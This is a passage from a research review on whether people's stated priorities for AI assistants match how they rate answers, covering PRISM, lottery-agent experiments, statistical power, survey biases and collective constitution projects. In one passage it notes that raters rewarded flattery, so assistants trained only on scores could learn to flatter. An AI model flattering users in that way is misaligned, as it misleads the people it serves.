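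Another test measured whether knowing a rater's background helps predict which of two answers that person will prefer. Letting the weights on features depend on demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85), the largest drop from any single kind of personal information. In the version of this test planned in advance, the drop was 0.32 points, which could have been chance. When that version used stated priorities and reasons as well as demographics, the drop was 0.66 points.

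This result is about λ, because the model let groups reward different features but had no term for group differences in the match. It also doesn't show that groups reward the same features. With 15 background variables and 12 features, for example, a model must estimate 180 extra weights, and errors in those estimates could easily hide small group differences.

### A similar question about lotteries

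No published study of AI ratings appears to estimate δ by age, gender or culture. The nearest test of who has the larger gap is by Ellis and Huang, who analysed how 267 American adults chose between pairs of lotteries. After 13 choices, each person wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent was then given the person's choices and another only the instructions, and both predicted the person's next 13 choices. On average, the agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%.

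The difference between the two agents was smaller for people more comfortable with AI tools and for more patient people. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may be better at writing informative instructions, or more willing to make the effort. The difference was larger for people who more strongly disliked compound risks, which are gambles that take place in several stages. Ellis and Huang measured more than a dozen characteristics, including personality, education, age and gender, so one or two of these links could be due to chance.

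Ellis and Huang's most detailed result concerns people whose choices depart from standard economic theory. Suppose someone chooses between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and later between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so under the theory, they should prefer the same prize both times. But many people choose the smaller prize the first time and the larger one the second time. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person, including reversals in the opposite direction.

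Ellis and Huang's regression estimates that, for people with no reversals, the agents are about 77% accurate with instructions and 78% accurate with choices. For people with all four reversals, the estimates are about 61% and 68%. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences involve more considerations, which makes them harder to put into words but not harder to act on.

Both agents did worse on people with many reversals, so if one group's statements predict its choices poorly, the group may be hard to predict from anything. Ellis and Huang could distinguish uninformative statements from unpredictable choices because they also knew how well each person's past choices predicted later ones. A study comparing groups' AI ratings would need the same baseline.

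Their results don't apply directly to raters. Practice with AI might make people better at writing instructions, but setting a slider for factuality takes little skill. People who are comfortable with AI could therefore write better instructions without following their own priorities any more closely when they score answers.

### How large would a difference have to be?

Whether a study is likely to find a difference depends on its standard error. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real, which requires roughly:

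smallest difference usually found = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for four out of five estimates to exceed that threshold. For the match on text proxies in the United States and the United Kingdom, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.29, or about 0.8. That is ten times the match that Chen and colleagues estimated in either country.

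Their figures also allow a rough estimate for perceived profiles. The overall match of 0.93 has a standard error of 0.23, from 1,363 raters. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so a sample of 300 would have a standard error of about 0.23 × √(1,363/300) = 0.49. The difference between two such samples would have a standard error of 0.49 × √2 = 0.69, and the smallest difference usually detected would be about 1.9. A comparison of 300 Americans with 300 Britons would therefore probably detect a difference only if raters in one country followed their priorities twice as closely as PRISM's raters do on average, and raters in the other didn't follow theirs at all.

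Smaller differences take many more raters, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

| True difference in the match (perceived profiles) | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.9, about twice the overall match | 300 |
| 0.93, equal to the overall match | 1,300 |
| 0.47, half the overall match | 5,200 |
| 0.23, a quarter of the overall match | 21,000 |

These estimates are rough and probably optimistic. The same scaling predicts a standard error of 0.17 for the match on text proxies in a sample of 300, but the actual standard errors for the two countries were 0.19 and 0.22.

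PRISM can't provide such numbers, however researchers divide the raters. Splitting all 1,363 usable raters into halves, such as younger and older people, would usually reveal only differences above 1.3. Comparing the 60 raters from Asia with everyone else would usually reveal only differences above about 3.1. Kirk and colleagues warn that free choice of topics, a wide range of people and models, and numerical scores all limit the dataset's statistical power.

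A small study that finds a significant difference is also likely to exaggerate it. Suppose the match really differs by 0.47 between two groups of 300. Only about one study in ten would find a significant difference, and its estimate would have to be at least 1.36, nearly three times the true difference. If many researchers made such comparisons and published only the significant results, readers would conclude that groups differ far more than they do.

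Finding no significant difference between Americans and Britons, or between new and experienced users, is not evidence that the groups are alike. To support the claim that they are, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be unimportant, then show that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit. If they chose ±0.2, for example, the interval for the two countries, −0.56 to 0.58, would be much too wide.

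### Differences in how groups use sliders

More raters would make any difference in γ between groups easier to detect, including false differences, which can arise from how the groups use the importance slider. Using more or less of the scale changes γ, although setting every slider higher by the same amount does not. Suppose one group spreads its answers over the whole slider and a second uses only half of it, so that the same real difference in priorities covers 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second. If that difference raises the weight on an attribute by 1 point in both groups, γ per slider point will be 0.05 in the first and 0.10 in the second, and the second group will seem to follow its priorities twice as closely.

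People also judge themselves against those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) called this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Experts on East Asian and North American cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist, but attitude surveys didn't show it. The expected difference became clearer when the researchers told people which group to compare themselves with. In a survey about AI, someone who insists on politeness in a country where nearly everyone does may think their wish is ordinary and place the slider near the middle.

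The reference-group effect could also weaken the match between scores and weights in a group that combines several countries. If Germans and Brazilians use different standards, a score of 70 will mean different things in a group that includes both, and the scores will predict weights less well than they would in either country alone. A group from a single country would then seem to know its own preferences better.

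Chen and colleagues partly avoid these problems by comparing each rater's priorities with that rater's own average and spread. Researchers could also ask questions that don't depend on a personal standard, such as whether someone would rather have a short answer with one wrong date or one three times as long with none. Or they could ask people to divide 100 points among the attributes, which would force them to make trade-offs.

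Differences in how groups use the scoring slider are easier to fix. Suppose one group's scores for four answers typically span 60 points and another's span 40, although both groups like and dislike the same answers equally strongly. All of the first group's weights will be 1.5 times as large, and so will the amount by which they rise with stated priorities. Dividing each rater's scores by that rater's typical spread removes this difference. When Chen and colleagues did this for the whole sample, the match on text proxies remained indistinguishable from zero. Rankings also avoid the problem, but they lose information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

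### Ceilings and unreliable answers

Adjusting for each rater's own spread can magnify small errors when a rater's answers cluster near the top of the scale. Suppose a rater puts most attributes at 98, 99 or 100, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the mouse slips by one point, that rater's relative priority changes by a whole standard deviation. For someone whose answers have a standard deviation of 20, the same slip would change it by only 0.05 standard deviations.

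A group with many raters of this kind will have noisier measured priorities, so its statements will seem to match its ratings less well. If the true γ is 0.93 in two groups, but real differences in priorities make up 80% of the variation in one group's measured priorities and only 40% in the other's, the estimates would be about 0.74 and 0.37. A researcher could then report that the first group follows its priorities twice as closely, when the groups differ only in how much room their members had on the slider.

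Researchers can correct for this by asking the same questions twice, about a week apart, and measuring how consistent each group's answers are. PRISM asked only once before the conversations. A scale with more room at the top, or forced choices between attributes, would reduce the problem.

The comparison excludes raters who give every attribute the same importance. They were only 2% of the sample in PRISM, but if a third of one group answered this way, researchers would be comparing only the members of that group who distinguish between attributes with nearly all of another group. Counting the raters excluded from each group would reveal this.

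Correlation is also a poor measure of the match when priorities vary more in some groups than in others. If members of a group all want much the same things, their small differences in priorities will explain little of the variation in their weights, so the correlation will be low even if γ is the same as in a more divided group. Researchers should therefore compare γ itself and report how much each group's priorities vary.

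### Different meanings

Groups may also read the survey differently, for instance if "factual" suggests expert consensus to one group and unpopular truths to another. Translation makes the problem worse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite researchers who argue that the Japanese term for artificial intelligence suggests wisdom, emotion and sociability as well as reasoning. Japanese and British raters might therefore have different qualities in mind when they answer a survey item about an "intelligent" assistant.

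The perceived profiles are the best measure of the attributes so far, but they could also create a false difference between groups. A model's helpfulness profile averages judgements from the whole sample, which leans towards the United States and the United Kingdom. If South African raters find different models helpful, the profile will be a worse measure of what they mean by helpfulness. Their stated priority for helpfulness would then seem to predict their ratings poorly, even if they consistently rewarded what they found helpful.

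A direct check is to build separate model profiles for each group from some of its members' judgements and test them on the other members. If a group's stated priorities match its ratings better with its own profiles, the original difference was in what people perceive, not in how well they follow their priorities. This takes many raters, since each model needs enough judgements from each group. Replacing "helpful" with something more specific, such as "gives steps I can follow", would also help.

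### Different questions and different answers

Raters in PRISM wrote their own questions. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region predicted which topics people chose. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the links they tested were significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than raters from any other region, and Black raters asked about climate change less often than White raters.

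People can follow some of their priorities only when a conversation makes them relevant. Suppose safety-minded raters reward safer answers to questions about medicines, with a γ of 2, but nobody's ratings of recipes depend on safety. If one group asks about medicines half the time and another a tenth of the time, and the rest of their questions are about recipes, their average γs would be 1 and 0.2, even though both groups follow their priorities equally well when safety is relevant.

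Giving every rater the same questions removes this problem. But people may care less about answers to questions they didn't ask, so a study could include both shared questions and raters' own, and check whether the results agree.

The answers that raters see can also differ between groups. The average PRISM rater scored answers from 14 of the 21 models, drawn at random. These differences average out over hundreds of raters, but a group of 60 could by chance see more of the models that are both factual and fluent, or fewer that are creative. It helps to give every rater the same kinds of model, as in PRISM-X, but the models can still write different answers to different people. The comparison is exact only if all raters score the same fixed set of answers.

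PRISM-X randomised the models' positions on the screen. Raters ranked the model in the last position best 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, which Kirk and colleagues connect to reading from left to right. If they are right, people who read Arabic or Hebrew might favour the other side of the screen, and showing the models in a fixed order could make groups seem to prefer different models.

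### Many chances to find something

Seven attributes, three ways of measuring them and ten ways of dividing raters into groups would give 210 tests. Even if no group differed, about ten tests would be significant at the usual threshold, and researchers could plausibly explain each result by age or culture.

Chen and colleagues use the Holm correction for the separate attributes. It guards against false positives from running many tests by setting stricter thresholds for the smallest p-values. With seven tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one misses its threshold. The p-value for helpfulness's match on text proxies, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.15 after correction. Corrections also make real differences harder to detect, so it is better to choose one main comparison before collecting the data and to treat the rest as suggestions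 for later studies.

### A study that could settle the question

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that varies both the attributes and the concrete features of answers, and asks people about the same qualities before they rate anything. They intended it to explain the gap in general, but with larger groups and a few additions it could also test δ. To compare two age groups, for example, researchers could proceed as follows:

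1. Publicly register one main test, the average δ across a short list of attributes, along with the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Recruit equal numbers of younger and older people, matched on education, country and experience with AI, since age might otherwise stand in for any of these.
3. Ask everyone what they want from an assistant, using sliders, trade-offs and concrete questions about accuracy, length, warnings and criticism. Repeat the questions a week later to see how consistent each group is.
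4. Write several versions of the answer to each of a fixed set of questions. Some versions contain a false date and others don't, some are short and others long, and some agree with the user while others object. Independent experts confirm the facts, and a separate panel from each age group judges how accurate, helpful and candid each version seems.
5. Show each rater a random selection of these versions, in random positions and without naming the model, and collect both scores and rankings. Include some answers twice, to measure how consistent the ratings are.
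6. Estimate δ using the panels' perceptions, adjust for how consistent each group's answers and ratings are, and repeat the analysis with the experts' measures.

The two analyses in the last step would help explain any difference. Suppose older people's priorities predicted their ratings as well as other people's did when the raters themselves judged accuracy, but less well when experts judged it. Older people would then be following their priorities but missing more errors. If their priorities predicted their ratings less well on both measures, and their answers and ratings were as consistent as other people's, that would be much better evidence of a difference in self-knowledge.

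More ratings per person would reduce the number of people needed. In PRISM, about 92% of the variation in raters' estimated weights on length was noise. If weights on perceived attributes are equally noisy, detecting a difference of 0.47 would take about 1,900 people per group with 20 questions each, rather than about 5,200 with six. At PRISM-X's rate of £12 an hour, and assuming two minutes to read and score the answers to each question, paying two groups of 1,900 for their ratings would cost around £30,000. The perceived profiles in PRISM are so closely correlated that each rating provides little information about any one attribute. Varying the attributes independently could therefore reduce the number of people further, and a pilot study would show by how much.

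Testing whether the gap changes with AI experience requires a different study design, because frequent and infrequent users differ in many other ways. Researchers could follow the same people as they gain experience and compare how well their statements match their ratings before and after. PRISM-X shows that this is feasible but has to start early. Kirk and colleagues found that, among the 530 raters who returned after two years, 76% used language models more often than before, and the share who called themselves very familiar with them rose from 25% to 49%. Both rounds would have to include some of the same answers, so that changes in the models aren't mistaken for changes in the people.

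## Should developers rely on statements or on ratings?

Neither statements nor ratings are good enough alone. People's past choices predict their next ones slightly better than their own descriptions of what they want. But statements can express aims that people hold on reflection, and they can cover dangers that rarely come up in the conversations people rate. Relying on either source mainly disadvantages people whose wishes it records badly, such as raters in a minority or people who struggle to put their wishes into words.

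### The case for ratings

People can recognise an answer they like without being able to describe what they like about it. Ellis and Huang tested how much this matters when an AI agent has to act for someone. Participants in their lottery experiment had a reason to write good instructions, because the agents' decisions could determine their bonus, and they could look back at their 13 choices while writing. Even so, an agent given the choices matched slightly more of their decisions (74%) than an agent given the instructions (71%). An agent with no information about the person matched 65%, so the choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6.

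As few as two choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal departures from economic theory. Two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy to only 68%.

People left much of the information in their choices out of their instructions, even though it could be put into words. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, and an agent given these instructions matched 73% of decisions, about as many as the agent given the choices. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

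People also had trouble judging which source worked better for them. The choices were more accurate for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When people had to pick one agent to decide for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With just under 200 people in this comparison, the true figure could be from about 49% to 63%, so people may have done slightly better than guessing.

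A smaller study of email had a similar result. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imagined work emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards, people ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it hardly predicted their choices. The effort of writing the email predicted them best. A rule that weighted the factors by how important people said they were correctly predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights estimated from behaviour.

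Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a "complete preference inversion". People ranked effort almost as high as urgency (2.18 and 2.06 on average, where 1 is most important), and the rule based on statements correctly predicted only 27 fewer choices than the rule based on behaviour.

Both studies measure success by how well people's choices are predicted, which favours choices over statements as a source. Suppose someone tells an agent to avoid long shots because they always regret them, then picks a long shot themselves. An agent that followed the instruction would be counted as wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes their choices differ from what they say.

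Lotteries are also much simpler than chatbot answers. A lottery is a few prizes and their probabilities, so a choice between two reveals a lot about someone's attitude to risk. Two answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, and a score doesn't show which difference mattered. In PRISM, neither a rater's other scores nor their stated priorities improved predictions of which answer they would prefer. The lottery experiment is therefore good evidence that people write incomplete instructions, but only weak evidence that a few ratings would serve them better.

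### The case for statements

A person may want honest criticism and still give a high score to praise. Most raters in PRISM-X stood by their old instructions but also rewarded flattery. If a developer trains only on scores, the assistant can't learn from the training data that people might object to the result. A written statement can record that objection, even if the person's ratings sometimes contradict it.

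Statements can also cover situations that raters never see. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, looked for evidence of this by counting keywords in the instructions that PRISM's raters wrote before seeing any answers, and in the reasons that raters in another dataset, HelpSteer2, gave for particular choices. Words about safety appeared in 10.7% of the instructions but only 2.5% of the reasons, and words about fairness in 11.5% and 0.7%. Different people wrote the instructions and the reasons, in response to different questions, so the exact gaps mean little. But it makes sense that people choosing between two ordinary answers seldom mention dangers that neither contains.

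*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can read and debate a list of principles much more easily than it can interpret thousands of crowdworkers' choices. People can object to a rule before a developer trains a model on it, whereas a reward model may contain a preference that nobody has noticed.

The main weakness of this case is that people often state aims they haven't thought through. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, for example, interpret PRISM's instructions as the first things that came to mind. To get considered aims, developers would have to give people time, examples and opposing arguments, and few projects do.

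### From public statements to rules for a model

The best-known attempt to train a model on the public's statements is now mostly of historical interest. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275, and scored each one by how widely people accepted it. An algorithm sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the score was:

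group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.77 and passes. If 99% and 60% agree, it scores 0.59 and fails, although most people in both groups agree with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that a collective constitution still amounts to majority rule. The consensus score offers some protection, but only to the two groups the algorithm found. A religious minority whose members were spread across both groups could still lose every vote that mattered to it.

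Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one from the public and one from the AI company Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters judged the two models similarly, with no significant difference in helpfulness and only a borderline one in harmlessness.

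The project didn't compare people's statements with their judgements. A separate group of paid raters compared the models on general helpfulness and harmlessness, not on whether the answers followed the public's principles. The project had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also noted. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted.

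OpenAI worked in the other direction, from judgements to rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four responses to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and the company adopted some and rejected or postponed others.

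This compares the public's judgements with a company's statements, so it can't show whether people's judgements match their own statements. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment as one of the ways the company gets public feedback.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same project, came closer to comparing people's words with their choices. It used participants' criteria for each prompt, such as citing real trials of a universal basic income, to score new responses to 140 of the prompts. Then 982 people, about 70% of whom had taken part in the original study, ranked the responses. The response that better met the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the criteria matched about 75% of the crowd's combined ordering.

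The crowd's statements therefore predicted its judgements fairly well when both concerned the same prompt. But Hitzig and colleagues pooled the criteria, so their results don't show whether individuals preferred responses that met their own criteria. They had also rewritten one of the three responses to each prompt to meet more of the criteria. If that made it longer, some people may have preferred it for its length.

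### Who bears the cost?

Developers who rely on ratings still have to decide whose ratings to use and what to do when raters disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examines how these decisions change a model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated responses to gender-related prompts from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Many of the responses were offensive because an uncensored model wrote them.

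The paper reports that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than a difference in points. Ratings also varied a great deal within every group.

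Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on different versions of the data and had GPT-4o mini score the models' new responses. The table shows how much each decision changed the result, averaged over the seven models.

| Decision | Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' politics | Liberals or conservatives | 4.9 (emotional awareness) |
| Raters' ethnicity | White or Black raters | 4.6 (emotional awareness) |
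| Raters' gender | Women or men | 3.5 (toxicity) |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 4.4 (toxicity) |
| Disagreement | Every rating or a majority vote | 8.4 (toxicity) |
| Disagreement | Every rating or only unanimous ones | 20.3 (toxicity) |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 13.9 (toxicity) |

In each row, the first option produced more emotional awareness or less toxicity. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation. GRPO has the model write several responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The handling of disagreement and the training method made the most difference, more than the choice of raters.

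Part of the effect of disagreement may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous ratings would leave roughly 260 of the 1,761. Comparing averaging with majority voting is a better test, because both give each response a single rating. Averaging reduced toxicity by 22.9 points and majority voting by 15.8. Unless majority voting also discarded many responses, the difference suggests that minority ratings contain useful information.

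Suppose three people rate a response's toxicity as 5, 2 and 2. A majority vote records a 2, which drops the objection, while the average of 3 keeps some of it. If the objectors usually belong to one group, a majority vote will repeatedly remove that group's view, even though the developer never decided to exclude anyone.

These results don't show which group's model was better for users. GPT-4o mini classified responses as toxic or emotionally aware, and its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time. A group whose ratings produced a lower-scoring model may just have had a different standard. Nobody asked members of each group whether they preferred the model trained on their own ratings. The study also didn't collect stated priorities, so it can't show whether relying on statements would have served any group better.

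Relying on statements also has drawbacks. Huang and colleagues excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI after pilots produced poor data, so the public constitution leaves out the people least familiar with the technology. People who are uncomfortable with AI may also describe their wishes less accurately. In Lai and colleagues' study, stated and revealed rankings were negatively correlated among people with low comfort (−0.55) and nearly uncorrelated among people with high comfort (0.09). But the low-comfort group may have had as few as four people, since its reported average ranks (1.00 for urgency and 3.25 for effort) are consistent with a group of that size. Ellis and Huang's larger study found a similar link with comfort.

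### Can developers use both?

Developers could compromise by asking people about concrete features, such as how long an answer should be or whether it should include a warning. Raters' requests about length matched how they scored it. The strongest objection is that such details hardly help to personalise an assistant. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues improved predictions far more by modelling what raters in general like than by adding each rater's comments on concrete features. Asking everyone directly might work better than relying on the few who happened to comment, but the right length also depends on the question. CoVal has about 15 criteria per prompt, which is too many for users to fill in each time they ask something.

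Developers could instead combine general statements with people's reasons for particular choices. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a rater compared two responses to a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both politely asked for clarification, and the rater chose the longer one. The rater explained that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the rater wanted more detail.

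Bell and colleagues had a language model turn such reasons into five principles and PRISM's written instructions into five more. They compared this combined list with a list extracted from the choices alone by inverse constitutional AI. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the combined list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated principles from the two lists one at a time and agreed with both sets about equally.

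Choosing between two lists of principles is another kind of stated preference, and the people who chose never rated a model trained on either list. The researchers compared models trained on the two lists using 100 provocative prompts, and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model with the combined list and 37% from the other. That is a large difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show what users would rate highly in ordinary conversations.

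Using both sources is harder when they conflict. A list with five principles from each has no rule for which takes priority, so the AI model decides. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the agent given a person's choices and the agent given their instructions disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. When Claude had both sources, it followed the instructions in 67% of these disagreements, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A person could therefore give two assistants the same information and get different decisions, without knowing that the sources conflicted.

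Personal settings would let people with different wishes get different assistants. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to customisation within guardrails meant to prevent real harm. This could resolve disagreements about warmth or humour, where one person's choice has little effect on others. But choosing a setting is also a way of stating a preference, and people often can't tell which setting would serve them. Many will never change their settings, so whoever chooses the defaults still decides for most users. Learning from each person's ratings would avoid the need for settings, but in PRISM-X this worked only slightly better than learning from everyone's. Someone also has to set the limits that apply to everyone, including the rules on political and sexual content, where OpenAI found the most disagreement.

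Developers could also show raters where their statements and ratings conflict and ask what they want. For example, an assistant might point out that someone asked for short answers but usually rated long ones higher, then offer to keep answers short, make them longer or vary the length with the question. The person might explain that only the long answers had enough detail, which would resolve the conflict without overruling either the request or the ratings. Letting people correct inferred preferences improved predictions in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments on moral dilemmas and films.

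However, if developers had as few ratings per person as PRISM has, many of these conflicts would be noise. People can also invent convincing reasons for choices they never made, so someone might explain a pattern that doesn't exist. Developers would need enough ratings to show that a conflict recurs in new conversations before asking anyone to resolve it. Afterward, they would need to check whether the person is happier with the assistant that follows the revised instructions.
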